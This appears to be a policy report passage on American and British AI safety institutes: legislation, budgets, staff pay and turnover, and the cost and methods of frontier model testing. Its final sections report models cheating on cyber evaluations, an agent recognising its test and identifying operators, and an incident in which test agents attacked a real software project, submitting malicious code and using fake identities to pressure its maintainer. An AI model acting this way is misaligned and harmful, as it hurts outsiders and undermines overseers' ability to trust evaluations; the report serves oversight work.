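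In July, Transformer's sources said the centre was continuing its frontier model testing and research as before. Its technical staff included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who led its work on AI safety. The lack of a permanent director may matter little for routine work, but in an emergency a director would have to ask the heads of AI companies for access, argue for money in the middle of a fiscal year and defend an unwelcome result to the Commerce Secretary. An acting director who also runs a large standards agency has less time for these tasks. Candidates for the permanent job will also know that the White House dismissed one director within a week.

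### Attempts to write the American centre into law

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to give the centre a legal basis. Their proposals, three of which were under consideration in 2026, differ most in funding and authority.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill from April, would instruct the director of NIST to establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations". It would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027, the amount the centre already receives, and the section on the centre would expire after six years. The centre's director would be the head of NIST or someone the head of NIST chooses, so the bill would not have prevented the turnover of 2026. It does include one useful protection, which would allow staff and outsiders to report breaches of scientific integrity in confidence.

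The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, got further in Congress. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year". President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at the hearing that the centre could use more resources.

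Obernolte had offered a $100 million amendment in June and then withdrawn it. FedScoop reports that he thought it was too early to know exactly what the centre would need, while Transformer's sources point to a House rule that stopped the committee from going above $20 million. Both explanations may be true. The bill that moved forward contains a fifth of what its sponsor thinks necessary.

The most ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. Most Democrats objected to a clause that would override state AI laws, and by July the draft had almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

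In the United States, an authorisation only permits spending. Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation, which is often smaller. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, more than the bill the committee approved would authorise. The table shows roughly how many staff each sum would support, on IFP's cost assumptions.

| Sum per year | Where it comes from | Staff it would support |
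|---|---|---|
| $10m | Appropriation for fiscal 2026; Lieu's bill | 22 |
| $15m | Appropriation plus the loan | 33 |
| $20m | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
| $27m | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84m | IFP's estimate for all duties | 185 |
| $100m | Great American AI Act draft | 220 |

IFP points out that NIST has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories and that its leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it. A centre costing $84 million would take about 11% of the flexible part. The administration could therefore have enlarged the centre several times over without a new law from Congress, by taking money from other NIST research, but so far it has not done so.

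### The case against

One objection to a bigger centre is that it is limited by its lack of authority, not its size. Transformer argues that CAISI had little influence on the administration's decisions about Anthropic's most advanced models, although its staff were among the strongest technical people in Washington. No official or company has a legal duty to act on its findings, so they could ignore any further findings that more testers produced. This is a strong argument against increasing the centre's funding alone. It is weaker against the Great American AI Act, which would give the centre a formal role, and it does not show that 22 people could do the centre's present job if officials and companies did act on its findings.

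A law can also make a weakness harder to correct. Lieu's bill would bar government agencies from using information that companies share with the centre to regulate those companies, and it would rule out any power to require such information. These clauses could help the centre, since companies that lend their models voluntarily may be less open with a body that can punish them. But if a jump in capability persuaded Congress to make testing compulsory, it would first have to amend the law. The bill also calls the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the administration dropped within six months. Britain set up its taskforce, turned it into an institute and changed its focus without legislation, and a statute would have slowed at least some of these changes.

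Where to house the centre is another problem for anyone drafting a law. It is now in the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning that an American product is dangerous. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and nuclear expertise, but any move would occupy the centre's few managers for months, and a law that set its location now could put it in the wrong department.

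A centre of about 30 people could not easily grow to 185. Kratsios told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn more in the private sector. IFP accepts that outside organisations can do much of the research on new tests and that industry is already good at measuring general capabilities. These objections apply more strongly to spending $100 million than to spending $27 million, which would pay for about 59 people and roughly match IFP's reduced version of the centre.

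Most objections to codifying the centre are to particular clauses. A short law could give the director a fixed term and the centre several years of funding, and leave its methods and location open. Neither Lieu's bill nor the $20 million authorisation would do that much. Without such a law, the centre would most likely grow in the way Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI described to Transformer: capabilities increase, something frightening happens, and lawmakers suddenly want to enlarge it. At Britain's pace in 2023, the new staff would start testing unreleased models about 33 weeks after that.

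## Can governments hire and keep the experts they need?

Governments can hire skilled AI researchers for much less than companies pay, but they struggle to keep the most senior ones. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff on a pay scale that stops at £145,000. In 2026, its chief scientist left to start a non-profit, which several colleagues joined, and its chief technology officer gave up full-time work. The two leaders cited family and personal reasons, so better pay would probably solve only part of the problem.

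### How big is the pay gap?

The AI Security Institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026, lists five pay levels, from £65,000 for the most junior recruits to £145,000. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Star in May 2026, gave the same maximum (about $195,000). Only senior leaders can earn more.

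American federal pay has a similar ceiling. According to the America First Policy Institute, an ordinary federal employee could earn at most $195,200 on the 2025 scale. A few executive posts, most of which need Senate confirmation, pay up to $250,600. The think tank compares these limits with a median of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, a figure from Levels.fyi, which collects pay data from employees.

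AISI pays well for a British public body. *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, an October 2026 advert from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers £96,000 to £115,000 for a very senior researcher. But the civil service will pay some managers more than AISI pays its technical staff. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a job promoting the use of AI across departments, with a maximum salary £18,000 above AISI's maximum for technical staff.

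| Job | Pay | In dollars | Developer median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Level 3 | £65,000–75,000 | $87,000–101,000 | 5.0–5.7 |
| AISI, Level 5 | £105,000–115,000 | $141,000–155,000 | 3.2–3.5 |
| AISI, Level 7 (top) | £145,000 | $195,000 | 2.6 |
| Turing Institute, Distinguished Scientist | £96,000–115,000 | $129,000–155,000 | 3.2–3.9 |
| Cabinet Office AI director | up to £163,000 | $219,000 | 2.3 |
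| US federal employee, ordinary maximum | $195,200 | $195,200 | 2.6 |
| US federal executive maximum | $250,600 | $250,600 | 2.0 |

The multiples are rough. The one for AISI's top level is $500,000 divided by $195,000. It may understate the pay gap because the developer figure covers software engineers, who may earn less than research scientists, and because it compares a company's middle earner with a government's highest earner. It may also overstate the gap because the developer figure comes mostly from the United States, where technical salaries are higher than in London, and because Levels.fyi normally counts bonuses and shares as well as salary.

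Shares need separate treatment because their value can change so much. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Star. Shares worth $100,000 at the earlier price would then be worth $22.5 million, before dilution from later share issues. Someone who joins Anthropic today can't expect similar growth. But an experienced researcher at a developer may already hold such shares, and would lose any unvested ones by leaving for a government job.

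A government will therefore find it easier to recruit people who have never had shares to lose. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, which tries to break through models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. No public pay scale could match the highest private offers. A $2 million package is ten times AISI's maximum pay, though many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

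Narrowing the gap for everyone else would be fairly cheap, at least in Britain. Paying each of 100 technical staff £50,000 more would cost £5 million a year before pension costs and employer taxes, about 8% of the £60 million that the ministry had planned for AISI in 2026/27. The budget increase announced in October would cover that several times over. The raise would cut the top multiple from 2.6 to 1.9. The American centre's $10 million appropriation can support about 22 people, and paying each of them $100,000 more would take 22% of it. The American centre therefore needs more money as well as looser pay rules.

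### What special pay and fast hiring can fix

AISI gets round the civil service pay scale with a "technical allowance" paid on top of the base salary. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Without the allowance, the institute's best-paid researchers would earn about what its most junior ones do now.

The allowance does not increase pensions, because the employer's contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary. At the top level, the employer contributes about £21,600 a year, and would contribute about £42,000 if the whole salary counted. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a promotion from one to the other adds nothing to the pension.

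The allowance can also shrink when base pay rises, leaving total pay unchanged. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an earlier AISI advert, lists the same Level 3 range of £65,000 to £75,000 with a base of £35,720. The base has since risen 12% to £39,850, but the total range hasn't changed. If the ranges stay fixed, inflation will make the institute's pay a little less attractive every year.

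Slow hiring was a separate problem. AI companies often have a recruit at work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service hiring, which by law must normally be through fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI asked it for help, and the two tested "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of specialists without an open competition if the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. The commission later raised the limit on the number of appointments and extended the approach to other organisations.

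These approvals remove a legal delay but don't make selection quick. The August advert for AISI's cyber team lists a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews, the last with senior leaders. Appointments made as exceptions are also fixed-term, so a specialist who wants to stay needs another appointment. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, says rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. He adds that practices meant to make hiring fair, such as hiding candidates' names, can make niche talent harder to spot.

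Money and quick hiring cannot shorten security vetting. Britain's AI Security Institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. But according to its *Careers* page, Security Check clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the higher level, usually requires ten. The cyber advert makes Security Check clearance a condition of the job and asks for five years of residence. A researcher who flew in from San Francisco during a crisis could test a model straight away but might not see intelligence on who was misusing it until long after the crisis had ended.

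The residence requirement for security clearance is a strong argument for hiring before a jump, since foreign recruits can do useful work while they build up the required years. This works only if they stay. Those who leave after two years do so at about the time they first become eligible for the lower level of clearance.

American agencies have a wider choice of methods, most of which the America First Policy Institute describes.

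| Method | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses | Up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the federal personnel office | Total pay may not pass $250,600 |
| Critical position pay | Pay above that limit | The personnel office would have to extend it to AI roles |
| Direct-hire authority | Skips most hiring procedures; covers technical AI roles through 2028 | Doesn't raise pay |
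| Excepted service | Recruiting a particular person outside the usual rules | The personnel office decides which posts qualify |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Borrowing staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, with shared costs | Leaves out AI companies |
| Public-Private Talent Exchange | Borrowing staff from companies for a limited term | Only the Department of War can use it |

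Someone who already earns $195,200 reaches the $250,600 pay cap with a bonus of about 28%, so they cannot receive the full 50% that the rule allows. Direct hire helps an agency choose quickly among applicants, but the think tank considers it harder to attract suitable ones.

Most of these powers also fail to reach people who work at frontier developers. The American centre looked for experts through federal hiring, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Staff borrowed from the companies would bring newer knowledge, but they would be testing either their own employer's models or a rival's. The centre does have the advantage of an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wants already live.

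### Who leaves, and why a few departures matter

Neither institute appears to publish a turnover rate or an average length of service. The nearest official figure is for AISI's parent department, which had lost 148 employees by May 2024, about 15 months after its creation (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). This parliamentary answer doesn't separate out staff who worked on AI, and AISI had only about 30 technical researchers at the time, so the figure is almost no help in judging how well the institute keeps its experts.

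The available evidence is a handful of people whose moves are public.

| Person | Work at AISI | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief Scientist | Resolution, a non-profit that he co-founded; still advises AISI |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau | Alignment Team | Resolution |
| Jade Leung | Chief Technology Officer | Part-time Vice-Chair of AISI; fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
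| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser | Constellation Institute, an AI safety non-profit |
| Tom Reed | Pre-deployment testing | GovAI, a think tank, then the podcast of the non-profit 80,000 Hours |

Everyone in the table went to a non-profit, a think tank or a university, or kept a part-time role in government. This could mean the salary gap matters less than ministers fear, or that people who join a developer don't announce it in a public essay. In the second case, the table leaves out the departures best explained by pay.

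Irving's case is the best documented. He started at AISI in April 2024 and two years later explained his departure in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He called it his favourite job to date and said he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He also thought that working in government had become easier because the institute's results had earned it more freedom. Leung's move came at the end of September, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) put it down to personal circumstances. The top management also changed. By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

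Irving left AISI with Holness-Tofts, Pfau and other researchers from its Alignment Team, which had run a £30 million research programme. Their new non-profit, Resolution, works on making superintelligent AI safe. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it admits that its hiring may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has promised it $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The full grant is about twice what AISI had expected to spend in 2026/27. Governments now compete for staff with well-funded non-profits as well as with companies.

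A few departures can do more damage than an average turnover rate suggests. Suppose an institute loses 20% of its staff each year, and its work on biological weapons depends on four specialists. If each specialist independently has a 20% chance of leaving that year, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the chance that two or more leave is 18%. People who work together often leave together, as the Alignment Team's researchers did, so the chance of losing half the team at once is probably higher.

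The most senior staff are also hard to replace because their work crosses team boundaries. By the end of his tenure, Irving was spending about 80% of his advising time across most of AISI's research teams, on topics ranging from the statistics of evaluations to ways of drawing out a model's full ability. The Alignment Team did not test models before release, so its losses probably did little direct harm to that work. But the lack of a chief scientist would matter when someone had to decide whether to believe a surprising test result. In October, AISI's job board had eight entries, one of which invited expressions of interest in becoming a research director.

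Short stays are expensive even when every leaver can be replaced. To stay the same size, an institute must hire a number of people each year equal to its staff divided by their average length of stay. An institute with 100 technical staff must hire 50 people a year if the average stay is two years, and 25 if it is four. If newcomers need six months to become fully useful, the institute would spend a quarter of its payroll on people who are still learning in the first case and an eighth in the second. The federal Tech Force programme places technologists in American agencies for one or two years, so this cost is part of its design.

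The strain on staff is worst when models improve fastest. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"; 이, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times story, reported in September 2026 that several AISI employees had taken leave for mental health reasons or had professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intense testing before the release of new models and the experience of watching the technology spread and improve faster than expected. These accounts are anonymous, and there is no figure for how many people were affected. If they are right, a capability jump would increase the work while reducing the number of people able to do it, so an institute needs some spare staff in quiet months.

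### Does the mission keep people?

The usual explanation for AISI's success in hiring is that people care about the work. Some of its staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty". In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination on AI is important and under-resourced. Government can also offer things that no single company can. AISI's staff can take findings directly to senior officials, and they get access to unreleased models from several competing developers, whereas a developer's employees mostly see their own.

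All of this testimony comes from people who accepted the job, so it leaves out researchers who looked at the salary and never applied. The American Tech Force received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that public service has wide appeal, but expressing interest takes little effort and few of those people are likely to be experts on frontier models.

The departures suggest that a sense of mission attracts people better than it keeps them, because people committed to a problem can work on it elsewhere. Resolution offered Irving and his colleagues a similar purpose, their own research programme and a base in the Bay Area. Companies also compete for staff on mission, and the America First Policy Institute notes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission or ideology.

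The clearest evidence on pay and motivation comes from a very different job, community development work in Mexico. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, studied a government programme that randomly varied the salary it advertised at different recruitment sites, offering either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on tests of ability and showed no less commitment to public service. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and the results implied that a 10% rise in pay increased the supply of recruits by about 20%.

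The finding about commitment probably applies to AISI too, which eases the worry that higher pay would fill it with people who don't care about the mission. The 20% figure probably doesn't apply, because rural development workers don't have companies offering them several times their salary, and a 10% raise would barely affect the decision of someone with such an offer.

American financial regulators are a closer comparison. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2001 that more than 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, had left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1998 and 2000. In January 2002, Congress allowed the commission to match the higher salaries of the banking regulators. Departures then fell, but the dot-com crash had also reduced the pay and openings that Wall Street could offer, so it is unclear how much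 the higher salaries contributed. The commission could also draw on many thousands of qualified lawyers and accountants, while AISI and the American centre need people from a much smaller pool.

A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and use them to hire hundreds of extra reviewers, and approvals became faster. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues, compared review times with staffing and funding sources over several decades. It found that the amount of money for staff mattered much more to review times than whether the money came from fees or taxes.

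That is encouraging for a government that can pay for testers itself, as AISI's sponsor can, but less so for expertise, because reviewing drugs is a long-established profession with a steady supply of trained doctors and statisticians. An AI institute that doubled its budget might double its staff and still lack the four or five people who can interpret a result nobody has seen before.

### The revolving door

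Movement between government and industry brings in knowledge that an institute would find hard to develop itself. The AI Security Institute's leadership page listed a chief technology officer who had led OpenAI's governance team and a chief scientist who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like these know how companies train models, where test results tend to mislead, and whom to contact. Their knowledge loses value within a year or two as methods change, so an institute needs a steady flow of newcomers, and some turnover is useful.

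New staff may still hold shares in a company they will test, and staff who hope to leave may go easy on a future employer. Governments can deal with the first risk by requiring people to sell, as American rules generally do for staff with large holdings. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. He told the New York Times that with a mortgage it "wasn't a trivial decision". A rule like this protects the institute's reputation, but it may deter researchers whose shares have grown a hundredfold from applying.

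A past employer can also be a political liability, as Collin Burns's four days in charge of the American centre suggest. If experts from disfavoured developers stop applying, the already small pool of candidates will shrink further.

Officials' hopes of a future job are harder to police than their shareholdings, though the evidence from other regulators is less worrying than critics might expect. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting. Lawyers who later joined private firms had on the whole been tougher on defendants, by measures such as the damages collected and whether the chief executive was among the defendants, probably because a strong record in court impresses law firms. The study also found some signs of leniency in subgroups,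 including lawyers based in Washington.

A tester who quickly breaks a model's safeguards can show that result to future employers, so the prospect of another job may make AI red teams more thorough. This incentive is much weaker for judgments that outsiders can't check, such as whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable.

*Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (2016), by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the FDA. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. That looks worrying, but the study didn't test whether these career moves changed anyone's decisions.

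AI differs from both cases because it has so few employers. A departing SEC lawyer can choose from hundreds of firms, most of which will not have opposed the lawyer in a case. A departing AI tester who wants to stay at the frontier can choose from perhaps half a dozen companies, and will probably have tested models from several of them. A rule that barred testers for a year from joining any company whose models they had assessed would remove the clearest conflict of interest, but it would also close most of the private market to them for that year. A government that can't match company salaries would have to offer something in return, such as paid leave during the ban.

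## What computing power and tests does a fast, reliable assessment take?

Running a full set of hacking tests on a new model costs between a few thousand and about twenty thousand dollars, provided the developer supplies the computing power. Most governments could easily afford that. A reliable answer within weeks depends more on whether the institute already has hard enough tasks, scores from earlier models, staff who can interpret strange results, and a secure place to run the tests.

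### One assessment from start to finish

An institute first chooses which models to test. In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models then available. Once a developer grants access, staff connect the model to their testing software, check which version they have, and prepare a sandbox, a set of isolated machines on which the model can act. As a trusted partner, AISI can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the model's full ability.

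Testers use automated question sets early because they are quick. They put hundreds of questions to the model, and software scores the answers. But a model can know a lot about hacking and still be unable to hack, so testers also give it long tasks that require real tools. AISI has a suite of 71 narrow hacking tasks, which range in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those suited to an expert. The model succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of data, so software can check the result. AISI also runs larger simulated networks, such as The Last Ones.

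Expert red-teaming is the least predictable step. Specialists question the model by hand, follow up surprising answers and try to get past its safeguards. Software can now do some of this work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that could defeat the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Finally, staff compare the new model with earlier ones, read the records of its attempts and write a report for officials.

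| Step | What staff can prepare in advance | What has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Testing software, sandboxes, access terms | Connecting the model and checking its version |
| Question sets | Questions and automatic scoring | Running them |
| Long agent tasks | Tasks, simulated networks, standard tools | Adapting the tools to the model; the attempts themselves |
| Expert red-teaming | A list of available specialists; automated attacks | Nearly all of the manual work |
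| Comparison | Earlier models' scores | Placing the new model among them |
| Write-up | Report format, thresholds, list of recipients | Reading the records and judging what the scores mean |

If the developer changes the model, testers may have to repeat everything in the right-hand column. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. The later version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

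### Elicitation and the token budget

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give. They can improve the instructions, give the model better tools, let it try again after a failure or let it work longer. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers can only partly prepare for this work, since tools that suited the last model may not suit the next.

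How long a model is allowed to work now strongly affects its results in hacking tests. Testers measure the work in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and stop each attempt when it reaches a set budget. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the result because models got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

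In July, AISI published a broader study in *More compute, more capability*, a briefing for developers and policymakers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. It tested six of them, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge.

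For hacking, the researchers reused AISI's results from ten models on the 71 narrow tasks and five models on The Last Ones. Each model made five attempts at each task. The limit was 50 million tokens on the narrow tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced older material with a summary. It also showed the model whether it had succeeded, so the model could keep trying after a wrong answer.

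The success rate on the narrow tasks rose steadily with the budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and none completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The briefing also gives time horizons, meaning the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and The Decoder reports their doubling times.

| Measure | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
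|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Doubling time over the past year | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the higher figures are probably too low.

Tests with small token budgets understate risk because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so small budgets most underestimate the models that officials most need to understand. According to AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which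 could take it past a threshold in a risk assessment.

An attacker could also use the same tokens for many short attempts. In AISI's example, one success takes about 40 million tokens at the small budget (2 million divided by 5%) and up to 167 million at the large one. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, short attempts need fewer tokens per success, and repeating a small-budget test often enough would reveal the danger. But short attempts don't help with tasks that models solve only after 10 million tokens, and a new model may outperform earlier ones on those tasks.

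Larger budgets don't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model reached roughly its best score within the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the largest budget in common use added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model can't check a laboratory procedure on a computer, so it is unclear how much small-budget tests understate biological risks.

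Comparisons between models are also unreliable unless both had the same budget. When the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, and the gap on those tasks may differ at 50 million. Officials often can't check published results for this problem. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on these kinds of test, and 69% didn't give a token limit.

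### The price of a thorough test

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average in March 2026, and every attempt cost less than $60. The narrow suite takes 355 attempts (71 tasks, five times each), so it would cost about $3,550 at the average price and at most $21,300. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, at about $80 each, would add about $800.

Staff cost more than tokens at this scale. If each employee costs $350,000 per year, as IFP assumes, ten people working for two weeks cost about $135,000, more than six times the suite's maximum cost.

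The balance could change as token budgets grow. AISI has tested the latest models with more than 100 million tokens, and one recent model used up to 1 billion on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing software. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, running the narrow suite at 1 billion tokens would cost between $71,000 and $426,000 per model. Ten such assessments a year could use up to 43% of the American centre's $10 million appropriation.

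AISI's data also suggest that token needs rise roughly in proportion to task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If task length grows tenfold in a year, as METR's November doubling time implies, the token budget would have to grow 5 to 10 times. Falling token prices would offset some of the added cost.

Testers also need enough attempts to notice a rare success. If a model completes an attack one time in ten, it has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row (0.9⁵). To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%, testers need 59 failures in a row. Those 59 attempts would cost about $4,700 on The Last Ones alone. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by stopping tests where the result is already clear and continuing where it is uncertain.

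Spending more speeds up an assessment only to a point. Testers can run all 355 attempts at once, but the steps within an attempt have to happen in order, so the assessment takes at least as long as its longest attempt. Replacing one long attempt with ten short ones works less well for newer models. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens across ten attempts instead of using them in one.

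### Using a developer's computers or one's own

The prices above apply when the developer runs the model on its own machines and testers send requests through its interface. The institute then needs computers only for its own software and sandboxes, but it depends on the developer for speed, and the developer may be able to see the tests.

An institute can download an open-weight model and run everything itself, so nobody can cut off its access and its questions stay private. Testers can also retrain the model to see what an attacker could turn it into, because retraining may remove a safeguard. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training.

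A large open model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, so a single copy needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If all 355 attempts on the narrow suite used their full token budget, the model would process 17.75 billion tokens. Finishing in a week would take about 29,000 tokens per second, which would probably require many copies running at once.

The AI Security Institute has priority access to Britain's public computing programme, but only part of the computing power is its own. The programme is worth over £1.5 billion, compared with the £60 million that ministers had planned for the institute in 2026/27. Priority access would still be valuable after the sudden release of an open-weight model, when the institute would need many chips within days.

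Less is known about the American centre's computing power. On IFP's cost assumptions, the $10 million appropriation leaves about $1.5 million a year for contractors, grants and computing power together. Three or four assessments at 1 billion tokens could use all of it if each cost the maximum. The Department of Energy, which belongs to the taskforce that the centre chairs, has supercomputers, but the centre would need to have an agreement to use them in place before an emergency.

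### Tests that models have outgrown

According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved near-100% success in AISI's testing and began to exceed the limits of its cyber tests. When a model solves everything, testers know it can handle their hardest task but can't tell how much further it could go, which is a serious gap for a government trying to judge the size of a jump in capability.

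Failures can be misleading too. The first version of Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation, so the institute could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Writing much harder tests during an assessment would take too long, so an institute needs a reserve of them. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, tasks ten times longer than today's best models can complete would stay out of reach for about a year. The reserve should stay private, because developers could otherwise train on the answers, even by accident. In July 2026, NIST unveiled an AI Technology Evaluation that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils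 new AI evaluation platform*).

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

AISI has found cheating, which inflates a model's score, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The American centre has also worked on cheating in agent evaluations. Longer attempts give a model more time to find a shortcut, so an institute that raises its token budgets also has to check more carefully how models succeeded.

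People can't do all of this checking by hand. The roughly 40,000 old test records that AISI searched in the summer of 2026 contained close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 11,000 hours to read them all, or roughly six years of full-time work. AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help testers find the records worth reading closely.

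A model that recognises a test can distort the result in the other direction, by behaving better than it would in real use or by hiding an ability. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in one of its sandboxes to see what it could learn. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists this limitation: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

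A model's awareness that it is being tested casts less doubt on a positive result in a capability test than on a negative one. A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating has the skill, whether or not it knew the network was fake. A failure or a refusal is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently outside the test. Officials should therefore be more willing to act on a test that finds a danger than to relax after one that doesn't.

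### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. An agent that was supposed to be solving a simulated hacking challenge had been attacking a real software project. The agent was running on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. The institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters.

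In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour started on 25 July, but nobody was watching the tests live, so the alert came from general security monitoring. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

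AISI accepted part of the blame because it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

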